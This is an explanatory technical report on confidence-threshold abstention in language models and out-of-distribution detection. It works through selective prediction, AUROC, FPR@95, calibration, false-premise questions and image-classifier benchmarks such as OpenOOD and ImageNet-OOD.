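# Confidence-based abstention in language models on questions close to their training distribution

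## What does it mean for a language model to abstain when its confidence is low?

In machine learning, abstention means withholding an answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it might write next. A developer can compute a score from the probabilities of an answer and discard any answer that scores below a chosen threshold. This method takes almost no extra computation and catches many wrong answers to ordinary questions. It works less well on questions that read like ordinary ones but that no one should answer as asked. Image and text classifiers have a similar weakness with unfamiliar inputs that resemble their training data.

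Two requests from FalseQA, the dataset introduced in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), show the difficulty. Twenty hired annotators wrote questions that assume something untrue, then corrected each one with the smallest possible edit. One question reads "List a software that is developed by Edison." The corrected version replaces Edison with Bill Gates, and the annotators' answer is Windows XP.

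For both requests, the model writes an answer, the thresholded system computes its score, and the user receives the answer if the score is high enough. "Windows XP" will probably pass. For Edison, the model might write "the Kinetoscope", a film viewer that came out of his laboratory and is not software. The system doesn't check whether Edison developed any software, so the result depends only on the score. If the model spread its probability across several continuations, the score is low and the user gets no answer, which is the right result but has little to do with the false premise. If the training text links Edison to the Kinetoscope strongly enough, the score is high and the user receives the wrong answer.

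### Coverage and risk

This arrangement is called selective prediction. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) describes it for question answering. Given an input *x*, the model returns its best answer *ŷ* and a confidence *c*. The developer fixes a threshold *γ*, and the system shows *ŷ* if *c* ≥ *γ* and abstains otherwise. The result has two measures, coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and risk (the error rate among those it answers).

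The ten questions below, with invented answers and scores, are enough to work through both.

| No. | Question | Model's answer | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.97 | correct |
| 2 | Name some software developed by Bill Gates. | Windows XP | 0.93 | correct |
| 3 | Name some software developed by Edison. | the Kinetoscope | 0.88 | false premise |
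| 4 | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | 0.84 | correct |
| 5 | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much do I give her? | 50 mg | 0.76 | depends on her weight |
| 6 | Where did the 2021 French Open take place? | Roland Garros | 0.71 | correct |
| 7 | What is the longest river in Canada? | the St Lawrence | 0.55 | wrong (the Mackenzie) |
| 8 | When did Zuckerberg start Google? | 1998 | 0.48 | false premise |
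| 9 | What is the founding year of the University of Tartu? | 1802 | 0.42 | wrong (1632) |
| 10 | What did Julius Caesar dream on his tenth birthday? | a storm at sea | 0.30 | nobody knows |

With the threshold at 0.80, the system answers questions 1 to 4. Coverage is 40%, and risk is 25% because one of the four answers is bad (Edison). At 0.50, it answers questions 1 to 7. Coverage rises to 70%, and risk rises to 43% because three of the seven answers are bad. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. Risk usually rises with coverage, but not at every step. Answering only the first three questions would give a risk of 33%, and adding the fourth, *Middlemarch*, lowers it to 25%.

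These figures count any direct answer to questions 3, 5, 8 and 10 as an error. Many question-answering benchmarks leave out such questions. If a tester did the same here, the system would answer three of the remaining six questions at a threshold of 0.80, all correctly, for a risk of zero. At 0.50 it would answer five with one mistake, a risk of 20%. The system would look much safer even though the model and thresholds were the same. Removing the Edison answer would require a threshold above 0.88, and the system would then answer only two of the ten questions.

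*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways developers choose a threshold. They can fix the highest risk they will tolerate and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage they need and minimize risk. In the table, a developer who tolerates 25% risk gets 40% coverage, and one who needs 60% coverage must accept 33% risk. These figures apply to new questions only if those questions resemble the ones the developer used to choose the threshold.

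### AUROC and FPR@95

Coverage and risk depend on the threshold. To judge the confidence score itself, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another, with ties counting half. A random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.0.

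The AUROC depends on which two groups are compared. Among the six answerable questions, all four correct answers have higher scores than the two wrong ones (questions 7 and 9), so the AUROC is 1.0. When the six answerable questions are compared with the four that have no proper answer, the answerable question has the higher score in 16 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. The same scores therefore identify wrong answers perfectly but are poor at identifying questions the model should leave unanswered. A single AUROC is hard to interpret unless the report names the groups.

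FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. In-distribution inputs are the ones the system should handle, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and all others are OOD. If we treat the six answerable questions as in-distribution, the system must accept all six, since five would be only 83%. The threshold then drops to 0.42, three of the four other questions pass, and FPR@95 is 75%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses the measure in this sense and reports 34.7% for a standard confidence score on one pair of image datasets.

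Some benchmarks, such as *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), reverse the measure by treating OOD images as the positive class. Their FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the ten questions, this convention gives 67% (four of the six answerable questions), so figures from papers with different conventions can't be compared directly.

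### Softmax and the maximum softmax probability

A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, supplies the simplest confidence score. It first computes a raw number, a logit, for every class. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Because the exponential grows fast, modest changes in the logits can change the MSP a lot. For example, raising the top logit from 4 to 6 raises the MSP from 0.84 to 0.98. The probabilities always sum to one over the model's classes, so even an input that belongs to none of them receives a full distribution.

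Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect both inputs that a classifier gets wrong and inputs from a different distribution. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the MSP separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 0.93. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. This pairing has shaped much of the later work, but it assumes that wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs will both produce a low top probability, which need not hold for language models.

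A language model applies softmax over its whole vocabulary at each token. Combining the token probabilities into one score for an answer raises separate problems, but in this report "answer confidence" means any such score.

### Calibration is a different property from ranking

Abstaining below a confidence threshold depends on whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, not on calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For example, a classifier's maximum softmax probability averaged 80% on the CIFAR-10 images it got wrong, which is far too high as an estimate of the chance of being right. The score still helped separate right answers from wrong ones because correct classifications scored even higher.

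A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 30% of questions and outputs a confidence of 30% for every one. Its calibration is almost perfect, but every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can improve its error rate.

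Recalibration alone therefore cannot improve a poor ranking, because any recalibration that maps higher scores to higher scores keeps the answers in the same order. Squaring all the scores in the table would change the numbers but leave Edison above *Middlemarch*. Grimbly tested seven models on exam questions translated into 16 African languages. To keep the error rate they had in English, the models could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. Recalibrating each language separately brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy but did not change that share. To answer more questions at the same error rate, a system needs information that changes the order of the answers.

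### Abstaining in words

A chatbot that replies "I don't know" is also abstaining, even without a confidence threshold. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define abstention as a response that refrains from directly answering the question, including admissions of ignorance, caveats, and replies that point out what makes a question unanswerable. Since such replies have no fixed form, they used a second language model to judge whether a response abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

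Definitions of abstention differ on replies to questions with false premises. Under the judge's instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), any reply that challenges the premise counts as an abstention, even if it goes on to answer a corrected version of the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, accepts a refutation of the question as abstention but classes ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. A reply such as "Edison died in 1931 and wrote no software, but Bill Gates's company made Windows" is an abstention under the judge's instructions and arguably only a partial one under the survey's definition.

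Verbal and thresholded abstention can also interfere with each other. A reply such as "Edison wrote no software" gets a score like any other. A model that could phrase this correction in twenty ways may spread its probability over all of them, giving each a low score, and a threshold could then suppress the best available reply. Results for one form of abstention therefore can't be converted into results for the other. Studies of verbal abstention typically report recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, while thresholded systems have a risk–coverage curve and a threshold the developer can adjust.

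### Kinds of question that call for abstention

Kamath and colleagues distinguish between questions that no person or system could answer from the material given and questions that this particular model would get wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) expands this distinction into three states: an answerable question that the model gets right, an answerable question that it gets wrong, and a question that it should not answer at all. A single confidence threshold only separates high scores from low ones, so it groups the last two states together whether or not they have anything in common. These two states differ in answerability, which is whether a question has a determinate correct answer, regardless of whether the model knows it.

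Five kinds of question matter in what follows, and they call for different replies.

- **Unanswerable by anyone.** No one recorded Caesar's childhood dreams, and more context would not help. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, single out a stricter variety in which a formal rule excludes any answer. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, for instance, yet models return 0.
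- **False-premise.** The Edison and Zuckerberg questions have no direct answer, but a good reply exists, which is to correct the premise.
- **Ambiguous or underspecified.** The dog's dose, an example adapted from Kirichenko and colleagues, becomes simple arithmetic once the owner gives a weight. The useful reply is a question back.
- **Outside a deployed system's scope.** A bank's assistant that sorts requests into a fixed list of services may receive one about a service missing from the list. The request is perfectly sensible, and the system has nowhere to put it.
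- **Answerable but unknown to this model.** The founding year of the University of Tartu is in any encyclopedia. Events after the end of training also belong here. Low confidence is the right signal for such questions, provided the model shows it.

Kirichenko and colleagues say that their six categories, which include subjective questions, overlap and leave some cases out. Du and Hu add that a question may have no answer in the passage a model has been given but have one elsewhere, so whether it is answerable depends on what the model may consult. They warn against treating all unanswerable questions as one category, because the evidence that makes a question unanswerable differs from kind to kind. A method that detects impossible arithmetic may therefore not work on the question about Edison.

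### Which of these are out-of-distribution?

Research on classifiers distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. Covariate shift changes the form of the input but not the correct answer. Semantic shift introduces something the model has no correct answer for, such as a new class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives the example of a vision system with no bicycle class, for which a bicycle is a semantic shift and a familiar street at night is a covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that developers normally want a model to cope with covariate shift and reject semantic shift, though in high-risk uses such as medical imaging they may want it to reject both.

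The Gates question full of typing errors would be a covariate shift. The Edison question looks like a semantic shift, since no piece of software is a correct answer, but the comparison is imperfect. A classifier without a bicycle class cannot output "bicycle", whereas a language model can write "Edison developed no software". The model fails because it gives this correct reply too little probability.

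Zhang and colleagues' strict definition of OOD requires nearly all of the new distribution's probability to lie where the training distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars meet this definition for a classifier of animals. Among the five kinds of question, only the out-of-scope request clearly meets it, because the list of services defines which requests are in scope. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) calls such a case near-OOD, meaning the same domain with different classes, whereas far-OOD inputs come from another domain.

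Sources disagree about whether false-premise questions are OOD. Hu and colleagues argue that they are, because false premises rarely appear in natural text. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions they sampled from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In Natural Questions, a heavily filtered set of Google queries, the share was under 5%. Both groups may be right about the questions they studied, since FalseQA's annotators wrote deliberate absurdities, while Reddit users make honest mistakes about topics such as physics and hard disks. Such honest mistakes are common on the web, so questions containing them are probably not OOD for a model trained on web text.

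The idea of a single training distribution fits language models poorly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that these models are trained in several stages on different data, so an input can resemble the pretraining data but not the data later used to teach the model to follow instructions. Developers also often keep their pretraining data secret, so outsiders cannot check what it contains.

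So "close to the training distribution" needs a looser definition here. A near-distribution input is an OOD or unanswerable input that closely resembles, in wording and subject, the inputs a model handles correctly. This resemblance is at least partly measurable. Wagner trained a simple classifier to predict whether a question was unanswerable, using only the words in it. On SelfAware, a benchmark that draws its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87, so many of the unanswerable questions can be identified by vocabulary alone. On the Reddit questions in CREPE it reached 0.59, not far above guessing, which makes them a much better test of whether a confidence score reflects anything beyond the wording.

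## Why do classifiers stay confident on unfamiliar inputs that resemble their training data?

A classifier's softmax probabilities measure how well each known label fits an input relative to the other known labels. Developers who set a threshold on the highest one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), use it to judge whether any known label fits the input at all, which is a different question. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label uncertainty, or doubt about which known label is right, from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, or doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Either can be high when the other is low, so a score that measures label uncertainty will often be wrong about OOD uncertainty.

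Suppose a classifier sorts close-up photographs of eyes into cats and dogs using a single feature, the narrowness of the pupil. Narrowness runs from 0 for a round pupil to 1 for a vertical slit, and the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by *g* = 8 × (narrowness − 0.5). With two classes, the softmax depends only on this difference, and the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). Red foxes, which were not in the training data, also have slit pupils.

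| Photograph | Narrowness | Logit gap | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in daylight | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Fox in daylight | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Cat at dusk | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |

The fox gets exactly the same score as the cat because the classifier computes the same values for both. A threshold of 0.90 accepts the fox but rejects the cat at dusk, whose widened pupils lower its score. A threshold low enough to accept the cat at dusk also accepts the fox. Recalibration would still leave the fox with a higher score than the cat at dusk.

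Further training on cats and dogs would not help the classifier recognize that a fox is neither, because training strengthens a feature only if it separates cats from dogs. Ear shape or coat color might distinguish the fox from both, but the classifier can reach perfect accuracy on cats and dogs without using them. An input that shares few features with any class is more likely to produce small, similar logits and therefore a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), though this is not guaranteed.

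Li and colleagues produced the same failure in real networks. They trained a small network, LeNet-5, to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, then gave it images of dogs. It confidently classified dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. They also trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They scored its inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features are from the nearest class average, relative to the normal spread of those features. The score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs almost coincided with its features for cats.

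A network with a thousand classes has to learn many more features than one with two or three, so it might escape the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet-1K, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of their unfamiliar inputs came from *ImageNet-OOD*, a dataset that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built to supply such inputs. It holds 31,807 photographs in 637 other classes, all from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from. Yang and colleagues spent 26 hours picking out classes and images that nobody could mistake for one of the thousand.

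Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the networks reasonably spread their probability across those classes. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On striped patterns from a texture dataset, the networks were as confident as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the same scores did no better than guessing at telling the two apart. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted about two thirds of unfamiliar ones.

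### What the logits leave out

The last layer of the network accounts for part of this. By that stage the network has turned the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector *z*, and the logit of each class is the dot product of *z* with that class's weight vector. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the feature vector into two perpendicular parts, using the weight vector *w* of the predicted class:

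$$z = z_{\parallel} + z_{\perp}, \qquad z_{\parallel} = \frac{w \cdot z}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The first part lies along *w* and determines the predicted class's logit. The second part, the residual, is perpendicular to *w*, so it adds nothing to that logit.

Suppose the weight vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "dog" is (0, 0). A cat with features (4, 3) and a fox with features (4, −3) both get a cat logit of 4 and a dog logit of 0, so the classifier gives each a 0.98 probability of being a cat. Their residuals, (0, 3) and (0, −3), point in opposite directions, but the residuals don't affect the logits.

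In real classifiers, the logits of the other classes also depend on some of the residual, but this doesn't necessarily reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs. If the dog weights were (0, 0.5), the dog logit would be 1.5 for the cat and −1.5 for the fox, and the classifier would give the fox a higher probability of being a cat (0.996) than it gives the cat (0.92). In some networks, part of the feature vector also has no effect on any logit. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so this is true of at least 1,048 dimensions. A vision transformer with 768 features may have no such dimensions.

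For each class, the CORE method averages the residuals of some training images, about 13 on ImageNet, and records the direction of the average. It then measures how closely a new input's residual points in the direction recorded for its predicted class. Finally, it rescales this measure and the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits) in the same way and adds them. The residual alone was a worse detector than the energy score on two CIFAR-100 networks but a better one on three ImageNet networks, with an average AUROC of 0.843 against 0.820 on ResNet-50, for example. So the features of a large network hold evidence of unfamiliarity that is missing from its logits.

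It is harder to tell how much evidence the features contain that an image is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues estimated this by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. With the largest network they tried, even the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features.

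Existing detectors fell well short of the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs a model will receive can't choose the directions in advance.

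### Near and far inputs in image benchmarks

In OpenOOD v1.5, the largest comparison of detectors on near and far inputs, Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. For networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 photographs in 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, a smaller, hand-selected set. The far-OOD images are textures, photographs of plants and animals, and the varied OpenImage-O collection. With ResNet-50, the MSP reached an AUROC of 0.760 on the near images and 0.852 on the far ones. ASH, which sets the smaller features to zero before computing the logits, improved on the MSP by more than ten points on far images, reaching 0.957, but by only two on near ones, reaching 0.782.

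ImageNet has so many classes that Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to divide the datasets by meaning, so they labeled them near or far based on how well detectors had done on each. Near images are therefore harder by definition, which explains part of the gap in these figures. The difference in progress between near and far images is more informative, although Zhang and colleagues suggest it may partly reflect researchers' habit of designing and testing methods on far images.

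The CIFAR benchmarks avoid this circularity because their near and far groups depend on image content. The MSP follows the usual order on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.880 near and 0.907 far, but the order reverses on CIFAR-100, with 0.803 near and 0.778 far. Figures for individual datasets from Yang, Kim and Bahk help to explain the reversal. With a CIFAR-100 network, the MSP scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on most datasets, near or far, but only 0.68 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Resemblance to the training data makes misplaced confidence more likely, but the network was also often confident about digits, which look nothing like any of its hundred classes.

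CORE also reports more recent results on near-OOD images. The table shows AUROCs on the two near-OOD datasets for three ImageNet networks, the last two of which are transformers.

| Network | SSB-hard, MSP | SSB-hard, CORE | NINCO, MSP | NINCO, CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.707 | 0.676 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.794 | 0.835 |
| Swin-B | 0.764 | 0.831 | 0.858 | 0.909 |

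The gains are substantial on Swin-B. On the harder dataset, ViT-B/16 gains only one point and ResNet-50 does worse than with the plain MSP. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that their method weakens when the new classes are very close to the old ones, because the residuals also point in similar directions. They give the example of a network trained on CIFAR-100 and given CIFAR-10 images.

### Rejecting familiar things that look different

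Detectors can do well on images far from the training data by reacting to an image's style instead of its content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared eight newer detectors with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) across 13 networks. The largest gain over the MSP was 5.5 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source than ImageNet's. On ImageNet-OOD, which uses the same source as ImageNet but has new classes, the largest gain was under one point.

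This kind of success had raised scores even more on earlier benchmarks. Many researchers tested CIFAR classifiers on scenes from the LSUN dataset that had visible artifacts from careless resizing. The Mahalanobis distance had a published AUROC of 0.982 on these scenes. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.518 for the same method on properly resized scenes, using a network trained on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes.

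Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a score from only the mean and spread of each channel in a network's first layer. These statistics capture an image's style and very little of its content. With MNIST as the training data, the score separated the digits from letters, clothing and photographs with an AUROC above 0.997 on every dataset. A detector therefore doesn't need to recognize new content to do well on the standard MNIST test.

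The drawback appears when familiar classes are shown in a new style. Yang, Zhou and Liu added digits from photographs of house numbers and from another handwritten set to the MNIST test images and counted them all as in-distribution. These are covariate shifts, because the style of the digits changes but their labels don't. The MSP's AUROC against notMNIST, a set of letters, fell from 0.888 to 0.325, so letters usually got higher confidence than digits. This is a harsh test, because the added digits made up 78% of the in-distribution images.

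A medical version of the experiment gave a worse result. The researchers trained a network to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish region and counted X-rays from other hospitals as familiar. The network should have rejected CT scans, but the MSP had an AUROC of only 0.113 for telling the X-rays from the CT scans, which means that a randomly chosen CT scan got higher confidence than a randomly chosen X-ray almost nine times in ten.

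ImageNet networks have the same weakness in a milder form. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes as in-distribution, the MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near out-of-distribution images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones.

Newer detectors are more prone to this error than the MSP. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested whether detectors would rank artistic renditions of known classes above ordinary photographs of new ones. The MSP had an AUROC of 0.480, and all eight newer methods scored lower, the worst at 0.350. In one case, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but two of the detectors ranked it above only about 61% of the ImageNet-OOD images, down from 99% for the original photograph.

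A system that abstains should also withhold its wrong answers on familiar classes, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky repeated the ImageNet-OOD comparison with misclassified ImageNet photographs among the inputs to reject. The MSP scored 0.869 and beat every newer method. One of those methods, which uses the largest raw logit instead of the largest probability, had been slightly better than the MSP at detecting new classes. But it gained that lead by ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs higher, which works against abstention, while its ranking of the new classes hardly changed.

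### A ceiling on every detector

A more basic difficulty is that some near-distribution inputs overlap with familiar ones. ImageNet-OOD leaves out violas, for instance, because people can hardly tell them from ImageNet's violins without seeing the two side by side. The total variation distance, TV, measures how little two distributions overlap. If *P* is the distribution of familiar inputs and *Q* is the distribution of unfamiliar ones, TV is the largest difference between the probabilities *P*(*A*) and *Q*(*A*) over all sets of inputs *A*. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

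This distance limits the AUROC of any detector. A detector with a fixed threshold accepts some set of inputs *A*. Let *t* be the share of familiar inputs in that set and *f* the share of unfamiliar ones. By the definition of TV, *t* can exceed *f* by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1, so *t* ≤ min(1, *f* + TV). The AUROC is the area under the curve of *t* against *f*, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-\text{TV}} (f + \text{TV})\,df + \int_{1-\text{TV}}^{1} 1\,df = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

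If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.3, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.755, however large its network. This limit is 0.5 when the distributions are identical and 1.0 when they don't overlap.

The same ceiling applies to scores computed from a network's features or logits, with TV now measured between the distributions of those features or logits. This TV is never larger than the one for the raw inputs, because processing an input can lose information about where it came from but cannot add any. For the network trained on cars and trucks, it is much smaller. Photographs of dogs and trucks barely overlap, so a detector working from the images could be almost perfect, but the network's confidence on them overlaps so much that a detector using that confidence can do little better than guess. Li and colleagues likewise argue that the task is not inherently difficult,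 but that a network trained only on cars and trucks did not need to learn what makes a dog different. For violas and violins, the photographs themselves are hard to tell apart. A low AUROC alone is not enough to determine which of the two explanations applies.

### Why the density of inputs does not settle the matter

If classifiers discard the relevant information, a detector could instead model the familiar inputs directly and reject any input with a low probability density. Li and colleagues object that this density is not enough, because the best way to rank inputs depends on the ratio between an input's density among unfamiliar inputs and its density among familiar ones. The density among unfamiliar inputs cannot be worked out from the density among familiar ones.

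Their simplest example has one dimension. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and +2 the same score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and +2 probably isn't. Ranking by this density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking by the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density, which here means treating larger numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar, gives 0.92. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.68, which implies an upper bound of 0.95 on AUROC, so even the best possible detector can fall short of the bound. A badly wrong density model, with its mean far below zero, would rank the inputs almost as well as the ratio does.

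Density also depends on details that may not matter. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that distinguishes breeds will score every dog as less familiar than any cat. A developer who wants to detect other species needs a coarser model, and how coarse depends on which inputs the developer considers unfamiliar.

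Experiments on real images support this. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the fit of a density model to ResNet-50's features, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures, many of which it could reconstruct accurately without having trained on them. A later section covers the best rejection rule, which uses both the density ratio and the chance that the classifier is wrong.

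### Pretraining, ensembles and examples of the unfamiliar

Pretraining larger networks on broader data has been the most successful of several proposed ways to supply what a classifier's training leaves out. Li and colleagues cite Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), among others, as showing that this reliably improves detection, and their own measurements support this. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of the MSP was 83% for ResNet-18 and 56% for the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on images from across the internet. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller DINOv2 outperformed an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design on both near and far images. CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text, clearly outperformed the ordinary classifier only on far images.

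Li and colleagues reply that progress on near images is slow and that the remaining errors have the same causes as before. A network pretrained on the whole internet may well have features that distinguish a fox from a cat, but training its final layer on cats and dogs still doesn't teach it to use them. They also point out that some of the biggest gains on ImageNet-OOD came from networks whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD. Those networks had already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes during pretraining. This makes the gains weaker evidence that the networks can detect something new, though in practice a system trained on a wider range of data will encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs.

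Another approach is to use an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points, so an input on which they disagree gets a lower top probability. Kim and colleagues tested ten methods on a benchmark whose near-OOD classes share a category with the training classes. For example, a network might be trained on roses and tulips, then tested on orchids, poppies and sunflowers. An ensemble of five networks did best overall at detecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together, but every method worked well only on some kinds of unknown.

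Li and colleagues object that disagreement between networks reflects a shortage of training data rather than unfamiliarity. If every network in the ensemble has learned to rely on pupils, they will all agree that the fox is a cat. They argue that with unlimited data on the known classes, the networks would stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment, a method that averages over many plausible versions of a network's final layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grew, until it was hardly better than a single network. But that layer was linear, so enough data could leave only one plausible version of it. Large networks can agree on every familiar input and still disagree on others, so the argument shows that ensembles are not guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but leaves open how much they help in practice.

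Outlier exposure addresses the missing information most directly. The developer adds unfamiliar images to the training set and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class for those images. The table shows the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues obtained with the MSP and with outlier exposure.

| Training data | MSP, near | Outlier exposure, near | MSP, far | Outlier exposure, far |
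|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 of the 1,000 classes) | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

Most other methods failed to deliver a gain like the eight points on near images for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain largely to a resemblance between the outlier images used in training and one of the two near-OOD test sets. The images were similar in style and subject matter, though their classes did not overlap. On ImageNet-200, the gain was small for near images, and performance on far images fell slightly.

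Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about unusual images, can also make it worse at classifying unusual images of things it knows. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images barely changed, from 95.1% to 94.6%. But when Li and colleagues tested a similar network on corrupted or newly collected images of the same ten classes, outlier exposure cut accuracy by more than 10%.

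A developer can instead add an extra class for everything else, so that the classifier no longer has to choose among the known labels. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers. To catch them, the developer would have had to anticipate small animals other than porcupines and include examples of them in the extra class. Li and colleagues consider that unrealistic in many applications, such as self-driving cars, where each unfamiliar thing on the road may differ from the last.

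## Do text classifiers and early question-answering models fail in the same way?

Text classifiers make the same mistake as image classifiers by giving confident labels to unfamiliar requests that resemble familiar ones. Early question-answering models had a related but different problem. They answered by picking a span of words from a passage, and they still picked the right span fairly often on unfamiliar material, so rejecting everything unfamiliar would have discarded many good answers. It was hard to tell good answers from bad ones when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed.

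### Requests that fit none of the intents

A bank's assistant traditionally uses a classifier to assign each request to one of a fixed list of intents, such as "transfer" or "report fraud". Most public datasets for this task contained only requests that fit the list. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, added requests that match none of the intents. Their dataset, now known as CLINC150, has 1,200 of these out-of-scope requests and 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking.

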